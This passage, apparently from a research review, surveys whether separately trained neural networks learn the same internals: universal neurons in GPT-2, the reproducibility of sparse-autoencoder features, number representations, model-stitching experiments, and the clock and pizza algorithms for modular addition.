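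For language models, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, deliberately chose favourable conditions. They compared five copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that had the same design and training text but different random seeds. They correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. They also needed a baseline, because the best of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance. For this they multiplied each layer's activations by a random matrix, which approximately rotates them. The result holds the same information along arbitrary axes, so it shows how well a neuron would match if single neurons were nothing special. For neuron *i*, the excess correlation is

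excess(*i*) = average over the other models of [best correlation with a real neuron − best correlation with a rotated one]

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In the medium-sized GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons were universal, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.2% in the small GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, a model from another family. They took these low shares as evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

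Most of the few universal neurons were easy to interpret. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, there was a universal neuron that responded to that letter. Others responded when the previous token contained a comma, or when the text was medical. All five copies of the medium-sized model also shared a pattern in how neurons affect the output. Past the midpoint of the network, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years, become more common. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such sets outnumber them. Five Pythia models of different sizes had largely the same pattern. A shared pattern of effects on the output is closer to a shared circuit than correlated activations are.

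Gurnee and colleagues tested the causal effects of some neurons. For example, when they increased one neuron's activation, the model generally became less certain about the next token. But they ran these tests within single models and did not check whether matched neurons in two models had the same effect.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the search on five copies of the small GPT-2 at three points in training, using only 5 million tokens. The universal share rose from 4.7% to 5.7% over training. At the last point, it was 11.3% with a threshold of 0.4 and 2.4% with a threshold of 0.6, so the threshold affected the share more than training time did. Setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions much more than doing the same to other neurons, which suggests that universal neurons are important to each model. Showing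 that two matched neurons do the same job would require removing each from its own network and comparing the effects, or replacing one neuron's activations with the other's.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* left open whether larger models have fewer universal neurons. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, answered this for models from different families, using language models of up to 30 billion parameters and vision models of up to 5 billion. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most correlated partner. The number of matches *R* grew with the number of neurons *N* approximately as

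*R* = *c* · *N*^α, with α between 0.5 and 0.7

If the number of neurons grows tenfold, the number of matches therefore grows only three- to fivefold. The language models had from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, and the formula implies that the matched share falls over that range to between a seventh and a third of its starting value. Untrained networks had very few matches, with no consistent trend, so the growth doesn't come only from having more candidates.

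To explain the exponent α, Dravid and colleagues suppose that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The feature ranked *r* in importance has weight *r*^−β, where β is greater than 1. Isolating a feature, by giving it more of a neuron to itself, always helps, but with diminishing returns, and the total isolation available is proportional to *N*. The best allocation gives feature *r* an isolation of (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank *r*₀, and none beyond it. The total over all features is roughly proportional to *r*₀^β. Since this must equal the amount available, *r*₀ grows as *N*^(1/β), and so does the number of features clean enough to match across networks. This makes α equal to 1/β, so an α between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

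The theory also predicts that matched neurons become more selective as networks grow, and they did. One neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter model distinguished JavaScript from other code almost perfectly. But the theory assumes that networks trained on the same data rank features in the same order. If that assumption is right, large networks may have the same features but combine most of them into neurons in different ways. The falling share of matched neurons is not enough to tell whether they do. If neurons were the right unit to compare, the argument from convergence would predict a rising share.

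### Features from sparse autoencoders

One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic, and suggested that networks fit in more features than they have neurons by spreading features over many neurons, which is called superposition. If superposition is common, comparing networks neuron by neuron will miss features they share.

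A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing. It is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation vector *h* from a few items in a long list of features:

*f* = TopK(*W*ₑ(*h* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)

*ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*

The matrix *W*ₑ and the constants *b* and *b*ₑ give each feature a value, and TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*_d is the direction that one feature adds to the reconstruction *ĥ*. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make *ĥ* as close to *h* as possible. There are usually many times more features than neurons in the layer.

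Researchers can match the features of two autoencoders by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. If the autoencoders are trained on the same activations from one language model and differ only in their random seed, any mismatch comes from the method. Paulo and Belrose (2025) ran this test with strict one-to-one matching in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) varied the number of active features *k* in three runs on Pythia-70M, in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*.

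| Study | Language model and number of features | What counts as a shared feature | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B; 131,000 | Same partner by the weights that detect the feature and by its direction, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both, in two runs | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M; 32,768 | As above | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2; 16,384 | Cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in at least 95% of the other runs | 52% |
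| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M; 8,192 | Cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature in both other runs | 64% for *k* = 64; 56% for *k* = 128; 3% for *k* = 256 |

These shares are far above chance. When Lim and colleagues randomly rotated one set of features, no match reached 0.7. But the shares depend heavily on the settings. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap with longer feature lists and more active features, and more overlap with longer training. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, 81% of features were stable in an older type of autoencoder, which penalizes large feature values instead of keeping a fixed number of features. However, it accounted for only 83% of the variance in GPT-2's activations, compared with 89% for TopK.

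Higher consistency figures partly reflect a different measure. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reached a consistency of 0.80 with TopK autoencoders through careful design choices. Their score averages the similarity of matched features, so it isn't comparable to the share of features whose similarity exceeds a cutoff. Short training runs can also give misleading results. According to *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between runs is still within 1.5% of the similarity between random lists of features.

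Features that recur seem to matter more. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either stable features or four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable features' lower frequency, and put the reconstructed activations back into GPT-2. Removing the stable features damaged next-token predictions much more. When they ran the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, few features were stable, so the stability in the trained model isn't simply a product of the method. However, an automatic system for describing features gave high scores to many of the untrained model's features, so a plausible description is poor evidence that a feature is real.

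In the GPT-2 experiment, unstable features rarely reappeared one by one, but the subspaces they spanned did, so these features aren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using an artificial dataset with 80 features pointing in unrelated directions and 20 lying in the same plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Each run found the plane but divided it up differently, much as the image networks in *Convergent Learning* used different axes for the same subspaces.

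Features that point the same way may not be active at the same time, so Lim and colleagues also compared when features were active. The median correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best candidate. This makes the matches more credible, though all the runs used the same data in the same order, which probably made matching easier. A 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recommends treating an autoencoder's features as one valid approximate decomposition of a network instead of its true features.

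If two autoencoders trained on the same model have only half their features in common, autoencoders trained on two different models cannot be expected to agree more, even if the models work identically inside. A low share of matching features across models could therefore come from differences between the models or from the autoencoders.

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features from two language models by how strongly their activations correlated, without requiring the features to be identical. They then used SVCCA and RSA to test whether the paired features had a similar arrangement in each model. Similarity between middle layers was high compared with random pairings. But they first discarded pairs that responded to punctuation or blank space, and pairs with no keyword in common among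 the tokens that activated them most. The result therefore describes how matching features are arranged and gives little information about how many features match. Several of the model pairs were also closely related, such as two sizes of Pythia.

In *Towards Universality* (2024), Junxuan Wang and colleagues compared two models with more distant designs, the Transformer Pythia and the recurrent model Mamba. They matched features between the models by their highest correlation over a million tokens. This matching isn't symmetric, because a Pythia feature's best match in Mamba may correlate more strongly with a different Pythia feature. The share of matched features can therefore depend on which model the matching starts from.

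Two networks can also have mostly matching features but be unable to use each other's activations without a translation. The post *Features of SAEs are universal* describes a comparison of networks trained from different seeds, in which about 98% of features had a partner with a cosine similarity above 0.5. An autoencoder trained on one network still failed badly on the other's activations, because the two activation spaces differed by what looked like a random rotation.

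Crosscoders learn one list of features for two models at once. Each feature has a direction in each model, and the relative lengths of the two directions show whether the feature is shared or belongs mainly to one model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) points out that training favours features that help to reconstruct both models, which biases a standard crosscoder towards finding shared ones. A large proportion of shared features is therefore weak evidence of convergence.

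Few of these comparisons test whether matched features have the same causal effects. Gerasimov and colleagues mention a 2026 benchmark that removes matched features, or substitutes one for the other, and compares the effects. However, it matches features across autoencoders trained from different seeds, so it tests the reliability of the method more than the similarity of models.

### Numbers as a test case

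Researchers have studied in unusual detail how language models represent numbers, and they disagree about what the models have in common. Most of their accounts involve circles. A network can place a whole number *n* on a circle of period *T* by storing cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*) along two directions, so numbers that are *T* apart land on the same point. Models also arrange other repeating concepts in circles. Lan and colleagues cite work that found the months arranged this way in GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B.

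Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the representation of numbers in three mid-sized models as a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, found a separate circle for each decimal digit instead. Both groups supported their accounts by intervening inside the models.

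The two accounts agree about the last digit, because a circle of period 10 is a circle of last digits, but they differ about the tens. On a circle of period 100, each step is 3.6 degrees, so 39 is 3.6 degrees from 40 and 32.4 degrees from 30. On a circle of tens digits, 39 is at the same point as 30 and 36 degrees from 40. Two models could therefore have matching circles for the last digit and still represent the tens differently.

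It is hard to tell from Fourier analysis alone which account is right. Any code that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is a sum of waves with periods 10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2. The peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 that Fu and colleagues found in several designs thus fit a set of circles, but they also fit many codes that distinguish the ten digits. The other two periods are more informative, because a code that gave each digit its own unrelated direction would have equally strong peaks at all five.

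Sparse autoencoders add another ambiguity because they represent a circle with separate directions. A circle has no natural starting point, so one run might divide it into ten features and another into ten different ones. A feature-by-feature comparison would then show little in common between two models with exactly the same circle. For numbers, it is better to compare the planes that contain the circles than single directions within them.

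Even a circular feature shared across models may not come from arithmetic. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou et al., 2024) reports that models pretrained on general text used low-frequency features to approximate a sum's size and high-frequency features to get details such as whether it was even. Models that learned addition from random starting weights used only low-frequency features and were less accurate. Both kinds of model had to add, so the task of addition alone did not determine the features. Small networks trained only on clock-face addition do develop circles, but in that task the answers themselves repeat in a cycle.

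## Comparing whole layers across training runs and architectures

Separately trained networks have few neurons in common, but their layers could still be interchangeable if they hold the same information in different mixtures of units. Researchers test this by moving a layer from one network into another and checking whether the combined network works, or by scoring how similar the two layers' representations are. Most of these comparisons involve networks that classify photographs.

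### Stitching two networks together

To stitch two trained networks *f* and *g*, a researcher cuts each one into early and later layers, then joins the early layers of *f* to the later layers of *g* through a simple map *h*:

*F*(*x*) = *g*₂(*h*(*f*₁(*x*))), where *h*(*z*) = *Az* + *b*

Here *f*₁ is the early part of *f*, and *g*₂ is the later part of *g*. The researcher keeps both parts fixed and trains only the matrix *A* and the constants *b*, usually to make *F* do well at a task such as classifying images. The stitching penalty is the error of *F* minus the error of *g*. A penalty near zero means the later layers of *g* work about as well with the other network's representation as with their own.

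Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence* (2014). They replaced AlexNet's early layers with those of three other networks with a similar structure. One had been trained on ImageNet, like AlexNet, one on MIT Places, a collection of photographs of scenes, and one on a mixture of the two. They trained each map connecting the two networks' layers on ImageNet photographs, then measured how often the stitched network's top prediction was wrong. AlexNet on its own was wrong 43% of the time.

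| AlexNet layers replaced | Early layers from the ImageNet network | From the mixed network | From the Places network |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| First two | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| First three | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| First four | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| First five | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Without a map, the error was above 99%. With a map, the first two layers were almost interchangeable regardless of the training images. The later layers were less interchangeable, and the added error grew fastest for the network that had not been trained on ImageNet. That network had also been trained to name scenes instead of objects, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the images from that of the labels.

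Stitching tests whether a network can use a representation, not whether the representation has the same geometry as the one it replaces. In another experiment, Lenc and Vedaldi trained maps to compensate for turning a photograph upside down. From the third layer on, a map trained to reproduce AlexNet's usual activations matched them more closely than a map trained on classification, but the classification-trained map led to far fewer errors. The later layers evidently depend on some aspects of the activations much more than on others.

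*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) gives an example in which CKA and stitching disagree. Adding a thousand units of random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with the original layer but doesn't change the stitching penalty, because the stitching map can ignore the extra units. Stitching is also directional, since one network's layers may work in a second network even when the second network's layers don't work in the first.

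### The Anna Karenina scenario

Bansal and colleagues contrasted two extreme scenarios. In the "snowflakes" scenario, every training run produces its own incompatible internal structure. In the "Anna Karenina" scenario, named after Tolstoy's remark that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. If the second scenario holds, good networks should be able to exchange parts with little loss of performance, and parts from a better network should improve a weaker one.

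To test the first prediction, Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture but different random seeds on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The architectures included ResNets (a family of convolutional networks) of several widths and depths and a Vision Transformer. Wherever they joined two networks, the error stayed within about 3 percentage points of the originals, and the result was similar when the two had trained on separate sets of images. When the early layers came from an untrained network, the error rose much more, particularly when the join was deep in the network, so the map was not simply learning the task. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, also found that a single map of this kind could match convolutional networks with different starting weights surprisingly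 well.

Bansal and colleagues then stitched together ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with different objectives. One had learned from labels, and the others had learned representations from unlabelled images using SimCLR, SwAV or DINO before the researchers added a simple classifier. The stitched networks lost at most about 5 percentage points of accuracy. In a similar but smaller test on CIFAR-10, accuracy never fell by more than 3 points, although the CKA between the corresponding layers ranged from 0.35 to 0.9.

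The second prediction also held. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. Layers from a wide network improved a narrow one, but layers from the narrow network did not improve the wide one. Layers from late in a training run were also compatible with the same network at an earlier point in training.

These results made the Anna Karenina scenario credible for image classifiers. However, the two networks in each pair usually had the same architecture and always trained on the same kind of photographs, so the results provide little evidence about whether the task alone would have been enough to make them converge.

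### Why two seeds can differ and still fit together

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, CKA varied widely between networks that differed only in their seed, and was sometimes 0, even though the same networks could be stitched together easily. This may be partly because a task does not always determine the geometry of a representation.

Suppose a network has to reproduce two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that vary independently and by equal amounts. It multiplies each number *x*ᵢ by a weight *e*ᵢ to form its representation, then multiplies the result by a second weight *w*ᵢ to produce the output. The output is correct whenever *e*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = 1, so the task fixes the product of the two weights but neither weight on its own.

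Shi and colleagues prove a general version of what happens next. If training proceeds in very small steps, the difference *e*ᵢ² − *w*ᵢ² never changes, so it keeps the value that the random starting weights gave it. Suppose this difference is 1.5 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂ in run A, and the other way round in run B. Combining these values with *e*ᵢ*w*ᵢ = 1 gives:

- run A: *e*₁² = 2 and *e*₂² = 1
- run B: *e*₁² = 1 and *e*₂² = 2

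Both runs reproduce the two numbers perfectly, but run A stretches its representation along *x*₁ and run B along *x*₂. Their linear CKA is 4/(√5 × √5) = 0.8. The stitching penalty is zero, because multiplying A's first unit by 1/√2 and its second by √2 gives B's representation.

The starting weights determine the stretch, so more data would not bring the two runs together. Weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights, would do so because it favours *e*ᵢ² = *w*ᵢ² in every run. For linear networks that reconstruct their inputs, Shi and colleagues prove that weight decay makes the best solutions for a given sample of data agree on all distances. The training procedure is therefore responsible for some of the convergence that is attributed to the task.

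The nearest neighbours of an input can also change from run to run. Shi and colleagues report that their theory typically guarantees matching lists of ten neighbours only when the relative stretch between two runs is within a few percent. But real networks are not linear, and the researchers' experiments on trained networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions. The theory shows one way that runs with different seeds can differ, but it doesn't establish how much of the measured variation arises that way.

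### Stitching without a learned map

If two networks place their inputs at the same angles to one another, a researcher can stitch them without training a map. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, choose a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and replace each activation vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors:

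*r*(*x*) = (cos(*e*ₓ, *e*₁), cos(*e*ₓ, *e*₂), …, cos(*e*ₓ, *e*ₘ))

Here *e*ₓ is the network's representation of the input *x*, and *e*₁ to *e*ₘ are its representations of the *m* anchors. Rotating, reflecting or uniformly rescaling the whole space leaves the list unchanged. If the later layers of one network are trained to take such lists as input, they can also take lists from another network that uses the same anchors.

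Moschella and colleagues used this method to combine parts of networks with different seeds and architectures, including the early part of a network trained on ImageNet and the later part of one trained on CIFAR. According to Huh and colleagues, the method also let the early part of a text model trained in English work with the later part of one trained in French.

This is a stricter test than ordinary stitching because no map can correct a mismatch, but the match need not be exact. Moschella and colleagues compared FastText and Word2Vec, two collections of word representations built from different texts, using 300 anchor words and about 20,000 test words. On a scale where 1 means that every word's closest match in the other collection is the word itself, the two collections scored 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other. The neighbourhoods agreed much less. Of the neighbours a word had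 in either collection, the share that appeared in both averaged 0.34 in one direction and 0.39 in the other. Without the anchors, all four scores were zero.

Moschella and colleagues also trained about 2,000 networks to classify linked items in the Cora dataset, varying the seed, depth, optimizer and other settings. The more accurate networks tended to have representations closer to those of one accurate reference network. All the networks learned the same task from the same data, so accuracy was the main thing that could distinguish them.

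### What a successful stitch leaves open

Stitching can work even where the two layers should not match. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of one small ResNet to much earlier layers of another and still got high accuracy. They suspected that the map between the networks was producing a representation that differed from the one the layers after it normally receive but led to the same answers.

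This is possible because of how the map is trained. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) distinguishes task loss matching, which trains the map to improve the stitched network's performance on the task, from direct matching, which trains the map to reproduce the second network's activations. Most of the experiments above used task loss matching, which rewards any input to the later layers that gives the right answer.

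Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that networks can be stitched together well even when they represent quite different information. They first used images of handwritten digits in which each digit had its own background colour, so either shape or colour was enough to classify them. One network had learned to use shape and another colour. The colour network's early layers worked when stitched to the shape network's later layers at every point they tried, and the stitched network was more accurate than the original shape network.

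Because shape information might have leaked through the colour network, Smith and colleagues removed it. They trained a network on plain patches of colour and stitched its early layers into a network that had learned only from greyscale digits. After they trained the map between the two networks to pair each colour with a digit, the stitched network classified colours with 100% accuracy, although none of the colour images contained a digit. They also replaced the first network with random vectors scattered around ten central points, one for each class, and these also worked in a digit classifier.

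Smith and colleagues then repeated the experiment with larger networks. Stylized ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with misleading textures, which forces a network to rely more on shape. The birdsong network classified images of sound recordings into ten kinds of bird.

| Source of the early representation | Network that received it | Accuracy, earliest join | Accuracy, latest join | Receiver's baseline accuracy |
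|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet network | Stylized ImageNet network | 58% | 74% | 60% |
| Stylized ImageNet network | ImageNet network | 11% | 49% | 76% |
| ImageNet network, ten classes | Birdsong network | 15% | 88% | 78% |
| Clustered random noise | ImageNet network | 5% | 100% | 76% |

Smith and colleagues' explanation is that the later layers only need inputs that form well-separated groups. If a representation has one tight cluster per class, a simple map can move each cluster to a region that the receiving network assigns to a class. Accuracy fell when they spread the noise more widely around its centres, which supports this explanation.

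The results also weaken the evidence that one representation is better than another. Smith and colleagues found that early layers from the colour network could improve the shape network, and that the reverse held at some layers. Even stitching a network to itself raised its accuracy, so the stitching map must do some processing itself.

These results mostly concern the later layers of large networks. In the ImageNet and birdsong experiments, stitching at the earliest point failed, except when the ImageNet network fed into the Stylized one, where the result came close to the baseline. Lenc and Vedaldi's early layers are therefore better evidence of shared content than the late layers of networks with similar accuracy. The contrast between early and late layers is not complete, because the colour patches worked at every layer of the digit classifier. Smith and colleagues also think that training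 the map for longer might have made more of the early joins work.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* accepts that networks relying on different cues can be compatible. It attributes the problem to standard stitching ignoring invariances, the changes to an input that leave a network's representation the same. For example, a colour network could ignore a change from a 3 to an 8 on the same background, while a shape network could not. The paper proposes a form of stitching that accounts for these invariances.

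### Seventy-eight vision models

Stitching usually compares two networks at a time, which makes it hard to tell whether networks become more alike as they become more capable. Huh and colleagues studied this with 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training objective and data. They grouped the models by how well their representations transferred to the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), a collection of varied image tasks. They then showed every model the same photographs from Places-365 and calculated the average mutual nearest-neighbour score between the models in each group.

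Models that solved more of the VTAB tasks had representations more similar to one another. Huh and colleagues also drew a map that placed models closer together the more similar their representations were. The strong models formed a tight cluster and the weak ones were scattered, so they concluded that strong models are alike and weak models differ from one another.

Nobody seems to have retested this result with null calibration. Gröger and colleagues and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) both applied it to 204 pairs, but each pair consisted of a vision model and a language model. Calibration would probably make little difference to the result for the 78 vision models, because Huh and colleagues used the neighbour score, whose chance level is low.

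A more serious problem is that the models were grouped only by their performance on VTAB. Stronger vision models tend to be larger and trained on more data, and any of these differences could make them more alike. Today's training methods may also favour similar solutions.

### How similar current models are

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives recent figures for models that receive the same kind of input. It compares vision models on photographs from ImageNet, and language models on detailed descriptions that the AI model Gemini wrote of the same photographs. The main score is RSA, calculated over all pairs of images and also within each class. The within-class score tests whether two models agree on, for example, which of two dogs is more like a third.

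| Models compared | What the score compares | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Vision models of one family | Order of all distances (RSA) | about 0.95 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Order of all distances (RSA) | about 0.82 |
| Least similar pair of vision models | Distances between class averages (RSA) | 0.94 |
| Six language models from several families | Order of distances within a class (RSA) | 0.94 to 0.98 |
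| Pairs of vision models or pairs of language models | Nearest neighbours among 1 million or 15 million items | 0.35 to 0.62 |

These levels are high, particularly for the broad arrangement of classes. Koepke and colleagues treat DINOv2 and DINOv3 as separate families, but DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and Meta trained both on unlabelled images with related methods. The RSA of 0.82 therefore measures similarity between related models.

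The lower neighbour scores come from a harder test. In a collection of a million items, an input's nearest neighbours are all very similar to it, so two models must capture the same fine distinctions to produce the same list. Scores of 0.35 to 0.62 are far above chance, which is about 0.00001 for lists of ten neighbours, but they also mean that a large share of each input's closest neighbours differs between the models. The pairs tested included two sizes of the language model OpenLLaMA, and DINOv2 paired with the image part of CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions.

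The language models may agree partly because all six read the same descriptions. Two descriptions that share much of their wording are likely to have similar representations in almost any language model, and null calibration doesn't remove this effect. The models also learned from overlapping collections of web text, and most large language models are Transformers trained to predict the next token.

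These comparisons can therefore show that networks with similar designs and training data have highly similar representations, but not that a capable system with a different design and different training data would resemble them, because the comparisons include few such systems.

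## Small networks whose algorithms have been worked out

Nobody can write down the function that a photograph classifier or a language model ought to compute, or knows all the steps by which one computes it. Researchers can avoid both problems by training very small networks on exact mathematical tasks. Addition on a clock face with 113 hours, for example, has only 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A researcher can run every pair through a network, read all its weights, work out its steps and compare them with another network's. Because the training examples come from the table of right answers, two networks cannot agree merely because they learned the quirks of the same text or photographs. They may still agree because they share a design or a training method, but a researcher can easily vary those.

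These networks offer the best controlled test of whether separately trained systems learn the same algorithm. However, different teams have inferred different algorithms from the same kind of network, which has led to a dispute.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. This is modular addition, written 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named two methods networks can use to do it. Both begin by placing each number on a circle, with 0 at 0°, 1 at 30°, 2 at 60° and so on.

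The clock method adds the angles. The numbers 8 and 6 sit at 240° and 180°, which add up to 420°. A full turn is 360°, so this is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

A network stores each point as a cosine and a sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) for 8 and (−1, 0) for 6. With α and β for the two angles, the network can find the coordinates of the sum from two trigonometric identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5

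sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β = (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and this point. The answer 2 scores 1, the answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and the rest score lower. The method requires multiplying a value that depends on one input by a value that depends on the other. Attention, the part of a Transformer that sets how much each position in the input draws on the others, can do this multiplication.

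The pizza method averages the two points. The average of the points for 8 and 6 is (−0.75, −0.43), which points towards 7, half of 14. The average for 0 and 2 points towards 1, on the opposite side of the circle, although both sums equal 2 modulo 12. Each answer therefore corresponds to a line through the centre, and the line for 2 runs through 1 and 7. The points closer to this line than to any other answer's line form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

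To find the right slice, a network has to treat opposite directions as the same. It can do this by doubling the angle, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* (it is never off by more than about 0.17). Doubling 30° gives 60°, and doubling 210° gives 420°, which is also 60°. ReLU units compute absolute values easily, since |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so this method needs no multiplication. If θ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for a candidate *c* is approximately

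|cos(θ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(θ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The second factor is the clock method's score. The first is the length of the average, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6.

That first factor is the method's weakness. For 8 + 2, the points are (−0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87), and their average is (0, 0), so every candidate answer scores zero. The same happens for 1 + 7 and 3 + 9, so the method cannot distinguish these three sums, which are 10, 8 and 0. The clock method gives the right answer for 8 + 2 because it adds the angles, and 240° + 60° = 300°, the position of 10.

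A network can add further circles with different frequencies. On a circle of frequency *k*, neighbouring numbers are *k* times as far apart, so the numbers come in a different order. This does not solve the problem on a 12-hour clock, because circles with an odd frequency keep 8 and 2 opposite, and circles with an even frequency put 4 and 10 in the same place. The pizza method therefore cannot distinguish 10 from 4 as the answer to 8 + 2. Zhong and colleagues used a clock with 59 hours, on which no two numbers are exactly opposite, and which numbers are nearly opposite depends on the frequency. One of their networks had circles of frequency 17, 3 and 44. For two numbers 26 apart, the first factor in the formula is 0.03, 0.53 and 0.34 on these circles, respectively, so the network can still get the answer from the second and third.

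Zhong and colleagues tested this by reducing the network's stored points to a few circles. The network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three. It reached 100% only when they added three more circles that were strong where the first three were weak. A clock network reached 100% with three circles.

### The first decoded network

The dispute began with *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), in which Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible sums for training. The network memorized these examples after about 1,400 passes through them but got unseen sums right only after about 10,000. Researchers call this delay grokking.

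Nanda and colleagues found that the network used the clock method on five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Of its 512 neurons, 433 each closely followed waves of a single frequency. Removing the five frequencies from the network's output made its predictions no better than chance, and removing everything else reduced its error measure by 70%.

A clock network with one circle gets every sum right, but only by a tiny margin. It needs several circles to widen that margin, whereas a pizza network needs them for a different reason. At frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. At frequency 35, it scores −0.99, so adding the two circles' scores puts it well below the right answer.

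Nanda and colleagues reported that four more networks, which differed only in their random seed, also used the clock method. Each had three or four frequencies, and no frequency appeared in more than two of the five networks. The networks therefore differed by the strictest standard, but for a prime number of hours, such as 113, the choice of frequency makes no difference to the task. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant reorders the numbers, keeps every sum correct and turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another. The number of frequencies is a more substantial difference, since no relabelling turns three circles into five.

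The training method also mattered, because without weight decay or some other penalty on complexity, the networks never got past memorizing. Tan, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Neural Collapse*, offer a theory of why a penalty favours circles. A network that sorts inputs into *K* classes usually ends up with output weights that point as far apart as possible, which takes *K* − 1 dimensions. For a 97-hour clock, that would be 96 dimensions, but a circle needs only two. Tan and colleagues calculate that the wider spread improves the training score by a limited amount however large *K* is, while the penalty on its weights grows in proportion to *K*. The circle is therefore the better solution once the penalty's strength exceeds roughly 1/*K*, and below that the 96-dimensional arrangement is better for the same task. However, the theory starts from output weights that already lie in one plane,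 whereas the networks that Nanda and colleagues decoded used three to five circles at once.

### Other groups: matrices or cosets

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into an element of the set. The rule must be associative, one element must leave every other unchanged when combined with it, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects also form a group, called *S*₅, whose rule is to do one shuffle after another. Unlike in modular addition, the order matters.

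Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalized the clock method to all finite groups. They used matrix representations, which are a mathematical tool and not the representations that networks form of their inputs. A matrix representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For a clock, the matrices are rotations. The general method has three steps:

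1. Look up the matrices for *a* and *b*.
2. Multiply them, which gives the matrix for *ab*.
3. For each candidate *c*, multiply the result by the matrix for the inverse of *c* and add up the diagonal entries.

The total in step 3 is highest when the final matrix changes nothing, which happens when *c* is the right answer. For a rotation by an angle φ, the total is 2 cos φ, so the clock method is a special case.

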